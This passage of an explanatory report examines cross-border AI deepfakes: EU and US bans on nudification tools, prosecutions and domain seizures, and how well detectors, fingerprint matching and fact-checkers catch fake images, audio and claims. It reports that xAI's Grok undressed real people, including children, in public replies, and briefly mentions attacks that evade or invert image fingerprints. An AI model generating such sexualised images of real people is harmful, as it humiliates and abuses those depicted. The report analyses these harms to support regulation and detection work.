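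The political agreement behind the ban covered both systems sold for the banned use and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A general image generator could therefore break the rule if its safeguards are weak.

The ban covers makers of tools abroad if they offer their services to people in the EU, Euronews (2026) reports, and national authorities can withdraw a product from the European market. Finding and fining the operator of an anonymous website will be harder. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, a day after the ban began, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. It was too early to judge the law, and no fines were reported in its first days, but most of these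 sites did not withdraw when it took effect.

The ban does not cover pictures that already exist. If someone in Europe used a nudification app in November, the image can still circulate in December, and the victim has to rely on other laws or the platforms' rules to have it removed.

### Grok and the location of the victim

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X found that Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, would put real people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise undress them in public replies. Musk responded that anyone using Grok in this way would "suffer consequences". Posts on the technology site Techdirt by Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn report that police then arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, some after X had reported them to the American clearing house for such cases. The posts also report that victims sued xAI, and that by July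 2026 xAI was suing a user.

A bikini picture may fall outside both new laws and so be legal to publish, even if it humiliates the person in it. The European ban covers intimate parts and sexual activity, and the American act takes its definition of an intimate image from an earlier statute that generally requires nudity or sexual conduct.

A company in xAI's position can geoblock a feature as well as a post, by switching off such edits only in countries that prohibit them. This protects people less than geoblocking a post does, because it depends on the location of the maker rather than the viewer, and the victim may be in another country. If an app stops undressing pictures only for users in Ireland, a man in a country without a ban can still use it on a photograph of a woman in Dublin and post the result where her friends will see it. To protect her, the company has to switch the feature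 off everywhere. The company might argue that, once it has blocked European users, it no longer offers the tool in the EU and is outside the ban.

American states also disagree with one another. Minnesota passed its own ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick considers the apps harmful and Grok's conduct shameful, but he thinks xAI has a good case because the law is much too broad.

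### Arrests, at home and abroad

Most of the known prosecutions under the US Take It Down Act began with arrests inside the United States. Cole (2026) reports that James Strahler received 15 years for crimes that included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against many victims (*First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). A single offence under the act carries at most three years, so the sentence must reflect other crimes or several counts. The U.S. Department of Justice announced charges in Brooklyn against Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez, who allegedly posted thousands of images and videos (*Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*).

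The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes an investigation that crossed borders. Italian police told American investigators about CFAKE.com, a site with hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women, including politicians, athletes and journalists. The Americans gathered evidence and shared it with France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cooperation against cybercrime, and French investigators opened their own inquiry. In June 2026, the United States seized CFAKE.com and a related address, SOCFAKE.com, and French police arrested someone in Nice on French charges and seized cryptocurrency.

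This case combined worldwide removal with an arrest. An American company runs the register of .com addresses, so an American warrant can take a .com address away wherever its owner lives. The site then stops working at that address in every country. A judge needed only probable cause that the owner was using the address to commit crimes under American law, a lower standard than a conviction requires. The warrant could therefore have the worldwide effect that Australia sought with its order, which American courts would not have enforced.

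The seizure did not delete copies that visitors had already downloaded, and anyone who has the files can open a site at an address registered elsewhere. The Justice Department did not identify the person arrested in Nice as the maker of the images. On a site of that size, many people may have made them.

### A clip that is legal where its maker lives

Suppose a man in Texas makes an AI video of an Austrian minister pocketing an envelope of cash. He posts it on Facebook as a joke, and viewers in Vienna believe it. American law protects it as parody, but an Austrian court finds that it defames the minister. By then, someone else has copied the video to a site run from outside the EU that has no office or staff in Austria.

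An order to hide the video on Facebook in Austria should be easy to enforce, because Meta has a large European business to protect and will probably obey. The court could also consider ordering worldwide removal under the 2019 ruling, but that would deprive Americans of a joke that is lawful in their country, and the Australian judge's objection would fully apply.

An order against Facebook doesn't bind the second site. The minister can get another order against that site, and EU law requires foreign online services that operate in Europe to appoint a legal representative there, but a site with no money or staff in the EU can ignore both the order and the requirement. The court could then tell Austrian internet providers to block the site's address, but a VPN gets around that block just as it gets around geoblocking. An American seizure like the one against CFAKE is not available, because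 nobody in this example has broken American criminal law.

The man in Texas faces the least legal risk. Countries normally extradite people only for conduct that both treat as a crime. Since 2010, the federal SPEECH Act has also barred American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that don't meet American standards for protecting free speech. An Austrian judgment could affect him only if he owned property in Europe or travelled there.

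If he had made a realistic sexual forgery of the minister instead, publishing it would probably be a crime in Texas as well. American police could then arrest him at home. The second site would still have no office in Austria, but if it used a .com address, an American court could order the address seized. Whether the maker's country forbids the content can therefore matter more than where the platform has its office.

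Many misleading clips that cross borders are legal even where people watch them. Much of what the foreign-run pages posted about British decline was probably lawful in Britain, so a court would have no grounds to order its removal. Other cases fail earlier because nobody knows who made the clips. For the videos of weeping Ukrainian soldiers, police would not know which country to send a request to.

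## Where detection can find a clip, and where effort does most good

A platform can label, hide or remove a clip only after somebody has found it. A detector can assess a new item from its content alone, and copy-matching can recognise versions of an item that somebody has already checked. Lead Stories used both approaches on the ship clip.

A detector can examine a clip that nobody has seen before, but it is often wrong. Copy-matching is much more reliable on close copies, but it finds only what is already in a database. The better method for a clip therefore depends on whether anyone, in any country, has already checked it.

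### Judging new images

Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on images posted to X from 2023 to 2025. They used 10,866 images that they had classified as AI-generated and an equal number of genuine images with misleading captions, matched by year, so guessing would score 50%. Three of the systems, SPAI, RINE and BFree, are specialised detectors. The other three are general models that read both images and text, and the team asked them only whether each picture was AI-generated or real.

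| System | AI images detected | Genuine images wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 15.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% |
| BFree | 52.7% | 27.8% | 62.4% |
| RINE | 52.8% | 30.5% | 61.0% |
| SPAI | 41.5% | 24.7% | 58.3% |

The best accuracy was about 70%. Gemma 3's score may be too high, because the team had also used Gemma 3, together with the users' notes, to sort the images into types. If it misclassified a genuine picture as generated both times, the error would be scored as correct.

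The detectors caught a smaller share of the more recent AI images. RINE caught 74.69% of those from early 2023 but only 39.34% of those from late 2025. BFree fell from 71% to 42% and Gemma 3 from 82% to 62%. The share of genuine images wrongly flagged stayed fairly level. RINE's accuracy for late 2025 was 54%. If that half-year contained equal numbers of AI and genuine images, RINE flagged about 31% of the genuine ones, only slightly less than its rate for AI images.

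The team attributes the decline to newer generators, whose pictures lack the flaws that older detectors were trained to find. It ran the published detectors without retraining them, so a version trained on recent output would probably do better until the next generators appeared. Stronger general models have also come out since the test, so 70% is not necessarily an upper limit.

The systems also made different mistakes. All three specialised detectors missed a picture of the pope with a rainbow flag, while the general models recognised it as AI-generated, perhaps because the scene was implausible. On a more ordinary scene of Joe Biden, the detectors were right and the general models were wrong. Running both kinds could catch more AI-generated images, but flagging everything that either kind flags would also combine their false alarms.

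### What recopying does to a detector

A clip that crosses borders has usually been compressed and cropped several times. Karageogiou, Bammey and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects detectors in *Evolution of Detection Performance throughout the Online Lifespan of Synthetic Images*. They followed four AI images that fact-checkers had already exposed, a satirical picture of the pope and three supposed scenes from the war between Israel and Hamas. Reverse image searches found 2,833 relevant web addresses containing 955 different image files, some with added text or inside memes.

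The team ran 12 detectors on these copies and on genuine photographs. With the usual threshold, most scored close to 50% and the best reached 72.8%. The team also sorted the ordinary-looking copies of each image by date and compared the earliest quarter with the latest. Ten of the 12 detectors were worse at telling the later copies from real photographs, but the average fall was only about 3%.

That is far less than RINE lost when the generators changed, so a new generator seems to be a bigger problem for detectors than another re-upload. The comparison is rough because Karageogiou and colleagues studied only four images, all from older generators. A platform had probably compressed even their earliest copies, so the study can't show how much the first upload weakens detection.

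The team also tried a partial remedy. When a late copy arrived, software searched for near-identical images that the system had already received and used the average of their detection scores. This raised accuracy by 6.7% on average across 12 detectors, but one detector improved by 38% and the other 11 by just under 4% on average. If a detector misjudged the first copies, later copies also received the wrong score. Storing a fact-checker's finding in the database instead of a score would make the results for later copies more reliable.

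### Voices in other languages

Dubbing replaces the sound that a speech detector examines, so a detector that worked on the original clip may fail on the dubbed version. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected real and fake recordings of 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven platforms, including Douyin, Facebook, X and YouTube. They measured each detector's *equal error rate*, which is its error rate when the threshold is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. A perfect detector scores 0%, and guessing scores about 50%.

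Nine of the 11 detectors had error rates below 8% on a standard laboratory test. On the recordings from the platforms, all 11 had error rates between about 40% and 50%. The detector with the lowest laboratory error rate went from 0.15% to 49.4%.

No language was hard for every detector. One detector, AASIST, had an error rate of 5% in Hungarian and 54% in Ukrainian, while another had 1% in Hebrew and 80% in French. An error rate of 80% means the detector usually rated the real French recordings as more suspicious than the fakes. English and Chinese account for more than 19 of the 28 hours of audio, so the figures for Hebrew or Hungarian come from very little audio. The recordings also differ in platform and probably in the voice tool used, and the test can't separate those effects from the effect of language.

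Laboratory studies come closer to isolating the effect of language. *SpeechFake* (2025) trained detectors on English and Chinese speech and tested them in 46 languages, using only voice tools that also appeared in the training data. The detectors did worse in languages they had not been trained on, especially French and Hindi, but the drop was smaller for a detector built on a model already trained on speech in many languages. *HQ-MPSD* (2025) tested detectors on recordings in which only part of the speech is fake. The best system had an error rate of 0.29% in English, but every system did considerably worse in seven languages it had not been trained on.

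In *SPADE* (2026), which also deals with partly faked speech, models that had to locate the fake parts did much better on a new language than on a new voice generator. Training on several languages also helped. A model trained on five other languages had an error rate of 8.85% on Japanese, compared with 12% to 29% for models trained on one of the five.

Voice tools seem to leave similar, though not identical, traces in different languages. If the same tool makes the Spanish and Thai dubs of a clip, a detector trained on that tool's output has a fair chance of catching both. A tool the detector wasn't trained on would probably make detection harder than a change of language would.

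Results are also mixed for video detectors that compare a speaker's voice with the picture. *BabelFake* (2026) tested them in five languages, and no language was consistently the easiest or hardest. Given a random fake video and a random real one, the best detector rated the fake more suspicious at least 77% of the time in every language, and 84% of the time in Spanish.

*GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to tell AI-written texts from human ones. The organisers' multilingual detector was 95% accurate on texts like those in its training data but 75% accurate on the final test, which covered 15 languages, six of them new to the detector. The winning team scored about 79 out of 100 in the multilingual contest and 83 in the English one, on a measure that weights AI and human texts equally.

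### When most flags are wrong

Half of the images in the test by Chrysidis and colleagues were AI-generated. On a platform the share is probably much smaller, and this changes what a flag is worth. Suppose that a platform receives 10,000 images, of which 500 are AI-generated, and uses a detector with GPT-5-mini's rates, rounded to 55% detected and 15% false alarms. It would flag

- 275 of the 500 AI images
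- 1,425 of the 9,500 genuine ones.

Only 275 of the 1,700 flagged images, or about 16%, would be AI-generated. For every AI image it labelled, the platform would put the same label on about five real ones. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of images that are AI-generated, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. In the test p was 50%, and 79% of GPT-5-mini's flags were right. The detector is the same in both cases, and only p has changed.

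For about half of its flags to be right in this example, the platform would need to cut its false-alarm rate to 3% without missing more AI images. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more of these images. Google, OpenAI and other companies may have better detectors for their own output, but the same arithmetic applies to those detectors.

A detector is more useful to someone who already has reason to doubt a picture. If 40% of the images a fact-checker examines are AI-generated, then at the same rates 71% of the detector's flags are correct. The fact-checker can then weigh the flag against other evidence, such as an older copy or a clock that jumps backwards. A weak detector can therefore help a newsroom even if it is unsuitable for labelling every upload automatically.

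### Recognising a known picture or recording

A simple fingerprint reduces a picture to its broad pattern of light and dark. *MONET* (2026) presents a large collection of images for training generators and uses such a fingerprint to find duplicates. The software turns each picture grey and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels. A mathematical transform then describes those pixels as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and the software keeps the strengths of 64 of the broadest. Each strength becomes a 1 if it is above the median and a 0 if it is below, which gives a 64-bit code.

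To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their codes differ. The codes 10110010 and 10010011, for example, differ at two. With 64-bit codes, pictures that differed at two positions were copies that looked the same, apart from compression or tiny changes. Those that differed at four were still the same image, with slight changes in resolution or colour. When the software allowed more differences, it began to match unrelated pictures with a similar layout. Flipping the picture, cropping it heavily or adding a watermark can defeat this method, so the developers added a second step, in which a trained model compares longer descriptions of each image.

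Kazempourradi and colleagues measured how well such methods recognise altered copies. They set the threshold so that unrelated images would match only once in ten million comparisons, and the best method recognised 75.5% of the altered copies. Its training data was restricted to non-commercial use. The best method licensed for commercial use recognised 65.0%. Most false matches came from near-identical pictures in a product catalogue. AI images could cause similar false matches, because people can generate many slightly different versions of one scene.

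A matching system needs this strictness because it compares each new picture with every entry in the database. In the earlier example, 500 of the 10,000 images were AI-generated. If 200 of those were copies of entries in a shared database of 10,000 known AI images, a system that recognized 75.5% of copies would find 151 of them. Each genuine picture would have a 0.1% chance (10,000 ÷ 10,000,000) of a false match, which gives about 10 false matches among the 9,500 genuine pictures. About 94% of the matches would be right, compared with 16% of the detector's flags.

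| | AI images found | Genuine images flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 275 | 1,425 | 16% |
| Database of 10,000 known items | 151 | 10 | 94% |
| Database of 1,000,000, same 200 copies | 151 | about 900 | 14% |

Matching finds fewer AI images than the detector in this example because 300 of the 500 had never been registered. If the database grew to a million entries without including any more of these images, the false matches would rise to about 900 and matching would lose its advantage. A very large database therefore needs a stricter threshold, which would miss more of the altered copies. These figures assume that false matches are equally likely for every pair, but real collections contain clusters of similar pictures.

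For video, software can compute a code for each frame. Kazempourradi and colleagues describe one method that scores two clips by the share of frames whose codes are close, so a shortened copy can still match the original. Young and colleagues note that storing codes for every frame and the soundtrack takes much more space than storing one for a picture. Software can also fingerprint the sound separately. If somebody dubs a clip, the new speech won't match the old recording, but the frames still can. If somebody puts a known cloned speech over new pictures, only the sound will match.

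People can deliberately alter a clip to avoid recognition. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that changed images just enough to escape widely used fingerprints, and others that reconstructed recognisable images from the fingerprints alone. Reconstruction is a particular danger for databases of sexual forgeries, because sharing the fingerprint of a victim's image could expose some of what the image shows.

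### Recognising a claim in another language

Fingerprinting can't detect a rumour that spreads without the original clip. The two TikTok commentators who repeated the false announcement attributed to Mark Carney never showed the fake video, so a system would have had to match what they said with an existing fact-check.

*Breaking Language Barriers with MMTweets*, by Singh, Scarton and colleagues, describes an English-language tweet claiming that Vladimir Putin had released 800 tigers and lions to keep Russians at home during the pandemic. A fact-check in Spanish had traced a photo used with the claim to South Africa in 2016. The researchers matched 1,600 tweets in Hindi, Portuguese, English and Spanish with fact-checks in 11 languages. In 43% of the 4,258 matching pairs, the tweet and the fact-check were in different languages. The researchers had chosen fact-checks that discussed tweets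 in other languages, so the 43% doesn't measure how often claims travel between languages. In 853 of the tweets, the false claim was at least partly in a picture or video, so a search of the words alone might not find it.

Automatic matching usually takes two steps, as in the system that Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, tested in 20 languages:

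1. Software turns the post and each fact-checked claim into embeddings, the lists of numbers that Quelle and colleagues used to group fact-checks, and retrieves the claims most similar to the post.
2. A language model reads the post with each retrieved claim and decides whether the claim is relevant.

The second step matters because the first returns many poor matches. Six people judged 16,000 of the retrieved pairs and found only 16% relevant. The team then compared seven language models' decisions with these judgments. The best model scored above 80% on a measure that gives equal weight to relevant and irrelevant pairs. Scores were about 4.5% lower when the post and the claim were in different languages. They were also lower for Slavic languages, Hungarian and Burmese than for many others. Translating both texts into English generally improved the scores.

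These results measure how well a model filters the fact-checks that the search found. To know how many the search missed, people would have had to compare each post with about 206,000 fact-checks. The models date from 2024. Current ones would probably filter better, but they still couldn't recover a fact-check that the search missed.

A language model can also judge a claim without looking for an earlier fact-check. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73%, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. Later models know more, but they would still need outside evidence to judge a claim about an explosion that happened that morning. The study also excluded claims that depended on an image or video, which are the most relevant to AI clips.

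### Where the fact-checkers are

A match is possible only if somebody has already checked the item or claim. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, counted 185 organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, in 70 countries. Classified by main language, 59 work in English, 102 work in 23 other languages, and the remaining 24 are each the only one in their language. If one of those 24 closes, speakers of its language lose certified fact-checking in that language.

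Some fact-checking organisations could close. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would stop paying fact-checkers in the United States. In a 2024 survey that Stewart and colleagues cite, only 26.7% of the network's members received no money from Meta. About 30% of organisations expected to publish less if they lost that income, and 8% thought they might close.

Volunteers don't fill the gaps evenly. Stewart and colleagues examined 671,358 Community Notes from September 2024 to June 2025 and found that 62% were in English. Indian languages had fewer than 700 between them, although India is one of the most active countries on X. This may be because the system reached India only in April 2024. Of 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes each, 42 had no note that raters approved for display.

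Some volunteers already use fact-checks from abroad. Among notes in languages other than English that cited a certified fact-checker, 30.6% linked to at least one that mainly publishes in another language. The share was over three quarters for Italian and 55% for Japanese. Raters approved 25% of the Japanese notes that cited a fact-checker, compared with 12% of all Japanese notes. Italian notes that cited one were not approved more often. The Japanese difference may also reflect the choice of subject, since fact-checkers prefer claims they can settle.

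### Spending effort at the tool

A tool that generates content can mark it before anyone copies it. One change to a popular image generator covers its output in every country and language, including clips that no fact-checker will ever see. A single change anywhere else would cover less.

The mark can't help detect content from tools that don't add it, and it works only if platforms preserve and read it. A toolmaker might avoid the second problem by registering a fingerprint of everything it produces, so that a platform could look up a copy that had lost its mark. But if the database held a billion images, a search at the error rate in the benchmark would return about 100 wrong matches for each picture searched. Kazempourradi and colleagues also found that adding a watermark changed one standard type of fingerprint enough that 62% of images no longer matched their original fingerprints. A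 toolmaker that uses both would have to compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

Toolmakers should still do this work first, because it is cheap for each item and makes every later check easier.

### Checking at the first upload

At the first upload, nearly all of a clip's views are still to come. Saju and colleagues cite research in which false posts collected 95% of their views within 24 hours, while the first notes on AI-generated posts typically take about 12 hours to appear. The file is also the closest to the original that the platform will ever receive. A correct decision at that point stays with the post through every repost.

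But nearly everything a platform would examine at that stage is harmless or will have few viewers, and the base-rate example shows how poorly a weak detector performs on such material. First uploaders are also often honest. With the volcano and the burning car, the trouble began with someone else's copy. A platform also seldom knows whether an upload is the first, because the original may be on a competitor's site.

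These objections apply mainly to expensive review of every upload. Reading marks and searching a database of known fakes cost little, and they produce few false alarms if the database is kept fairly small. A platform could also store each upload's fingerprint for a time, so that if a fact-checker later identifies a clip as fake, the platform can find all the copies it already hosts.

### Checking when a clip enters a new language or platform

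When a clip moves into another language or onto another platform, its new audience is the least likely to see the original caption or label. Someone may also attach a new claim to the clip at that point. Someone elsewhere may already have checked the clip, in which case the reviewer has to confirm an answer rather than find one.

Older research suggests that early movement between groups also indicates which items will become popular. Weng, Menczer and Ahn (2013), in *Virality Prediction and Community Structure in Social Networks*, studied a 10% sample of public English-language tweets from March and April 2012. They treated each hashtag as an item and used follower connections to divide almost 600,000 users into communities of closely linked members. Most hashtags stayed concentrated in a few communities, but the few that went viral had already spread across many in their first 50 tweets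 in the sample.

The team trained software to predict which hashtags would end up in the top 10% by number of users. Its predictions were about seven times as precise as random picks and over three times as precise as predictions that ignored communities. Random picks would be right 10% of the time, so the software was right about 70% of the time. If a platform did equally well with clips and had enough reviewers for 1,000 out of 10,000, they would see about 700 of the future top 1,000, compared with about 100 if the clips were picked at random.

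That result doesn't carry over directly to AI-generated clips. Weng and colleagues studied hashtags, and only in English, so treating a language border as a community border is an inference. They do give language as an example of what holds communities together. They saw one tweet in ten, so the first 50 in their sample correspond to roughly the first 500 posted. X's recommendations have also changed greatly since 2012. A popular clip isn't necessarily false, so a reviewer would spend much of the time on true stories.

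Checking at this point also requires the platform to detect when a clip crosses into another language. A platform that translates posts automatically can tell when readers of a second language start to receive a translation, and could then search the database for the clip and its claim. But a re-upload from another platform looks like any new post. Extra scrutiny of posts that cross languages could also be unfair to people who live between two languages, such as migrants, who would face it more often than others. A search for known items is easier to defend than a delay for all such posts, because it affects only the posts that match.

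For a clip about a worldwide event, reviewers' time seems best spent where the clip crosses into a new country or language. Checking there does little against a faked recording of a candidate for mayor, which can do all its damage in one town and one language.

### Paying for local fact-checkers

Many new claims require someone with local knowledge to check them. Deciding whether a couple was robbed in Paris requires calls to the police and perhaps to witnesses, whatever result a detector gives for the picture. Local fact-checkers also know which politician or doctor a scammer is imitating and how people will understand a joke. Cazzamatta and Sarısakaloğlu (2025), in *AI-Generated Misinformation*, compared 136 fact-checks from Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom and interviewed 13 experts. The topics, targets and intentions behind the AI-generated items differed between the three countries,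 as did the fact-checkers' methods.

No realistic increase in fact-checking would let people examine a large share of what is uploaded. Saju and colleagues, citing a 2021 source, put the world's output at about 110,000 fact-checks a year from more than 400 organisations, which is fewer than one a day for each. Many fact-checkers would also be examining copies of what a colleague abroad had already checked.

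Every entry in a database of known fakes exists because somebody identified the item or claim. If platforms cut fact-checkers to pay for matching, the database would soon contain mostly old clips.

### When a shared database beats local capacity

A shared database is most valuable when the same items reach many places. Suppose a language has one fact-checking team, which can complete 275 checks a year, and a donor can pay either for a second team of that size or for access to a shared database. The second team would add 275 checks. The number of extra clips that the database lets the first team answer is

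extra clips = N × k × m × (1 − c)

where N is the number of misleading clips that reach speakers of the language in a year, k the share that somebody elsewhere has already checked, m the share of those that matching finds, and c the work of confirming a match, as a fraction of a full check.

Suppose N is 5,000, m is 75% and c is one fifth. If 30% of the clips have already been checked elsewhere, as might happen during a war with worldwide coverage, the database adds 900, far more than the second team's 275. If 2% have been, because most of the clips concern local politics, it adds 60, and the second team is the better choice. The two add the same number when k, the share already checked elsewhere, is about 9%. Apart from the 275 and the rough value of m, these numbers are invented. Across all subjects, 3 in 100 fact-checks concern a claim found in several languages. That rate is below the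 break-even point, but it may be far too low for a small language that receives most of its clips from abroad.

The formula leaves out speed, which is an advantage of the database. A search takes seconds, and the crying-soldier clip had millions of views within three days. The formula also leaves out errors, which a shared database would spread, so each entry needs a named source and a way for people to challenge it.

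A shared database would work best if it held the finding on whether an item is AI-generated, the evidence for it and links to fact-checks in any language, and left the judgement about each new caption to people who can read it. A finding that a clip is AI-generated holds under any caption, but a finding that a post is false depends on its claim, which may change when the clip is shared in another country. Countries also disagree more about satire and politics than about whether a picture came from a generator.

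In languages with no fact-checkers, a match could still produce a useful notice without local staff, because a platform can translate "AI-generated" once and reuse it. The notice would have helped viewers of the volcano clip, whose caption depended on the footage being real.
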